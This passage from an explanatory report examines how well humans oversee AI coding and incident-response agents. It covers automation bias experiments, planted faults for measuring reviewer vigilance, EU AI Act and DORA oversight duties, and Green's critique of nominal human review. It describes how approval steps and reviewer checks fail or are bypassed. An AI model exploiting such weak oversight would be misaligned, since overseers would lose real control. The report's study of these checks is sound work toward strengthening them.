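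These preferences don't show that sign-off catches more faults. The developers all worked for one company that strongly encourages AI use, and only about 15% of those invited responded. Choudhuri and colleagues inferred each limit from a short written answer, although two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the classification. The results are more useful for predicting which rules developers will accept than for deciding which rules are safe.

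Companies could easily adopt one of the paper's suggestions, which is to hold developers responsible for how they reviewed a change as well as for how it turned out. Accountability research cited in the paper found that people reason more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain a decision, and tend to defend the decision when they have to answer for it only after the result is known.

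### Countermeasures to automation bias

Sorting gives reviewers more time for dangerous changes, but they may spend it confirming the answer an AI tool has already given them. One remedy is to have them judge each change before they see the tool's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong:

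| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | not applicable |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 27% | 48% |

People who were shown a wrong AI suggestion immediately scored 41 percentage points lower than people working alone. The three obstacles reduced that gap by 19 points, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions.

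The three designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment is evidence for making people think before they accept an answer, not for having them judge first in particular. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with the obstacles (57%) and without them (56%). The obstacles are therefore most useful where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with high-risk changes.

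The obstacles also had drawbacks. Participants found those versions of the system more complex, and they tended to like a version less when it helped them perform better in cases where the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the substitute, the gain was clear only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that judged such a measure by reviewer satisfaction would probably drop it. Jarmak adds that experienced reviewers might learn to type meaningless text to get past the obstacle.

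Nobody in the experiment reviewed code or had relevant professional knowledge, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The closest advice from software comes from Tufano and colleagues, who recommend showing an automated review only after the manual one. They based this on how reviewers behaved and did not test it. Doing a full manual review first also loses any time the tool might save. In the invented example, the company could require a manual review first for the 40 high-risk changes and let reviewers of the other 360 see the AI's comments straight away.

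A lighter version for an on-call engineer would be to write down two possible causes before opening the agent's report. This might take a minute, which is worth it if the agent has mistaken a lost cache for a rise in demand. If customers can't check out and yesterday's release is safe to roll back, she should roll it back first and think about causes afterwards. Time pressure could also weaken the measure. Jarmak cites a computational pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made automation bias errors more severe, though not more frequent.

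A company can also measure how vigilant its reviewers are by planting known faults in the review queue and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In software, Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used this method, but it measured vigilance only once and didn't test whether regular planted faults keep people alert. Jarmak lists detection of planted defects among the things a company could measure, but gives no evidence that measuring it improves review.

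Measuring the catch rate precisely takes time. Suppose the company plants two faulty high-risk changes a week. At 75 minutes each, reviewing them takes 2.5 of its 100 reviewer hours. If reviewers have caught 14 of 20 after ten weeks, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, or the measured rate will be too high. They must never reach production, so the deployment system should block them whatever the reviewer decides. The company should tell reviewers that it plants faults, though not when, because they may otherwise reasonably feel that it is trying to catch them out.

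A third idea is to warn reviewers when code is complex. Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more wrong edits in complex code, which suggests a warning might help there, but they didn't test one. Software could count nested loops or the number of services a change touches, then ask the reviewer to trace one case by hand before approving. This would slow the review of code that is complicated but correct. If the warning appears on half of all changes, people will probably learn to ignore it, as they do with approval prompts. Until someone tests these warnings, breaking up complex changes is safer because it makes review easier without relying on the reviewer to heed a warning.

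### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces with its 2026 amendments, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article as requiring that those people be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The wording in *Article 14 human oversight* emphasises systems that supply information or recommendations for people's decisions, which would include a diagnostic agent if it counted as high-risk.

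Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They see a mismatch in how it divides duties. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, while the deployer (the organisation using it) must assign competent people to oversee the system. But the bias also arises from conditions at the deployer, such as how it organises work, which the provider doesn't control. For example, a provider could include a clear warning with its agent, but the deployer could still give each reviewer 200 approvals a day.

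Proving a violation would also be hard. To show that automation bias affected a decision, someone has to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. In code review, planted faults would make bias easier to prove because the company knows the right answer in advance.

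Most tools in IT operations probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's Annex III counts AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The recitals describe safety components as systems that protect people, property or the physical infrastructure, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count. An agent that restarts the web shop's price service would therefore normally be outside the rule.

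The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including digital infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a supplier's promise of human control is real.

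Financial firms already have a duty that covers ordinary IT changes. Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 sets out detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Article 17 requires firms to keep the functions that approve a change independent of those that request and implement it. They must also document the purpose and scope of each change, test it in a controlled way and plan how to abandon or reverse it. Emergency changes need assessment and approval afterwards. (Some small firms follow simpler rules.)

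These duties closely match the evidence suggested above for the price cache, and they apply whether a person or an agent wrote the change. A bank engineer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it alone would struggle to show that the approval was independent. Article 17 doesn't mention AI, so it's unclear whether an AI reviewer could count as the independent approver. Even an independent approver, such as a colleague from another department, can approve a change without reading it.

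Awareness may not change behaviour much either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

### Whether required oversight excuses bad tools

Green argues more broadly that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the evidence he reviewed suggests that people can't do the checking these policies expect. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States did overrule their algorithms, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing.

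Requiring human review can reassure people even when the review doesn't work. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When that person misses one, they take the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company could do the same with an unreliable incident-response agent by adding an Approve button and, after an outage, blaming the on-call engineer who pressed it.

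Human review is easier to defend in software than in court, because an engineer can run a patch, compare a diagnosis with the live system and often reverse a mistake, whereas a judge can't test a prediction about a defendant before deciding. Reviewers working alone in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found half of the planted problems. That is a poor rate for a final check, but dropping review would also let through the half they caught. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the other purposes of oversight, though an engineer with no time to read the output and no power to reject it adds little to any of these.

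Green doesn't want to remove people either. He wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show that people can oversee it in that setting. The public should then review and approve their case. He also accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can work mostly alone on decisions that need little discretion, where too much human involvement could make the results worse. The low-risk changes in the invented example may be decisions of that kind.

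A company can apply the main part of this test without a public vote by measuring how often the agent is wrong and how many of those mistakes its reviewers miss. If 10% of an agent's high-risk changes are faulty and reviewers catch 70% of the faults, 3% of its high-risk changes still go live with a fault. A company that would refuse to run a tool that broke something important 3% of the time should also refuse this agent, even with an approval step.
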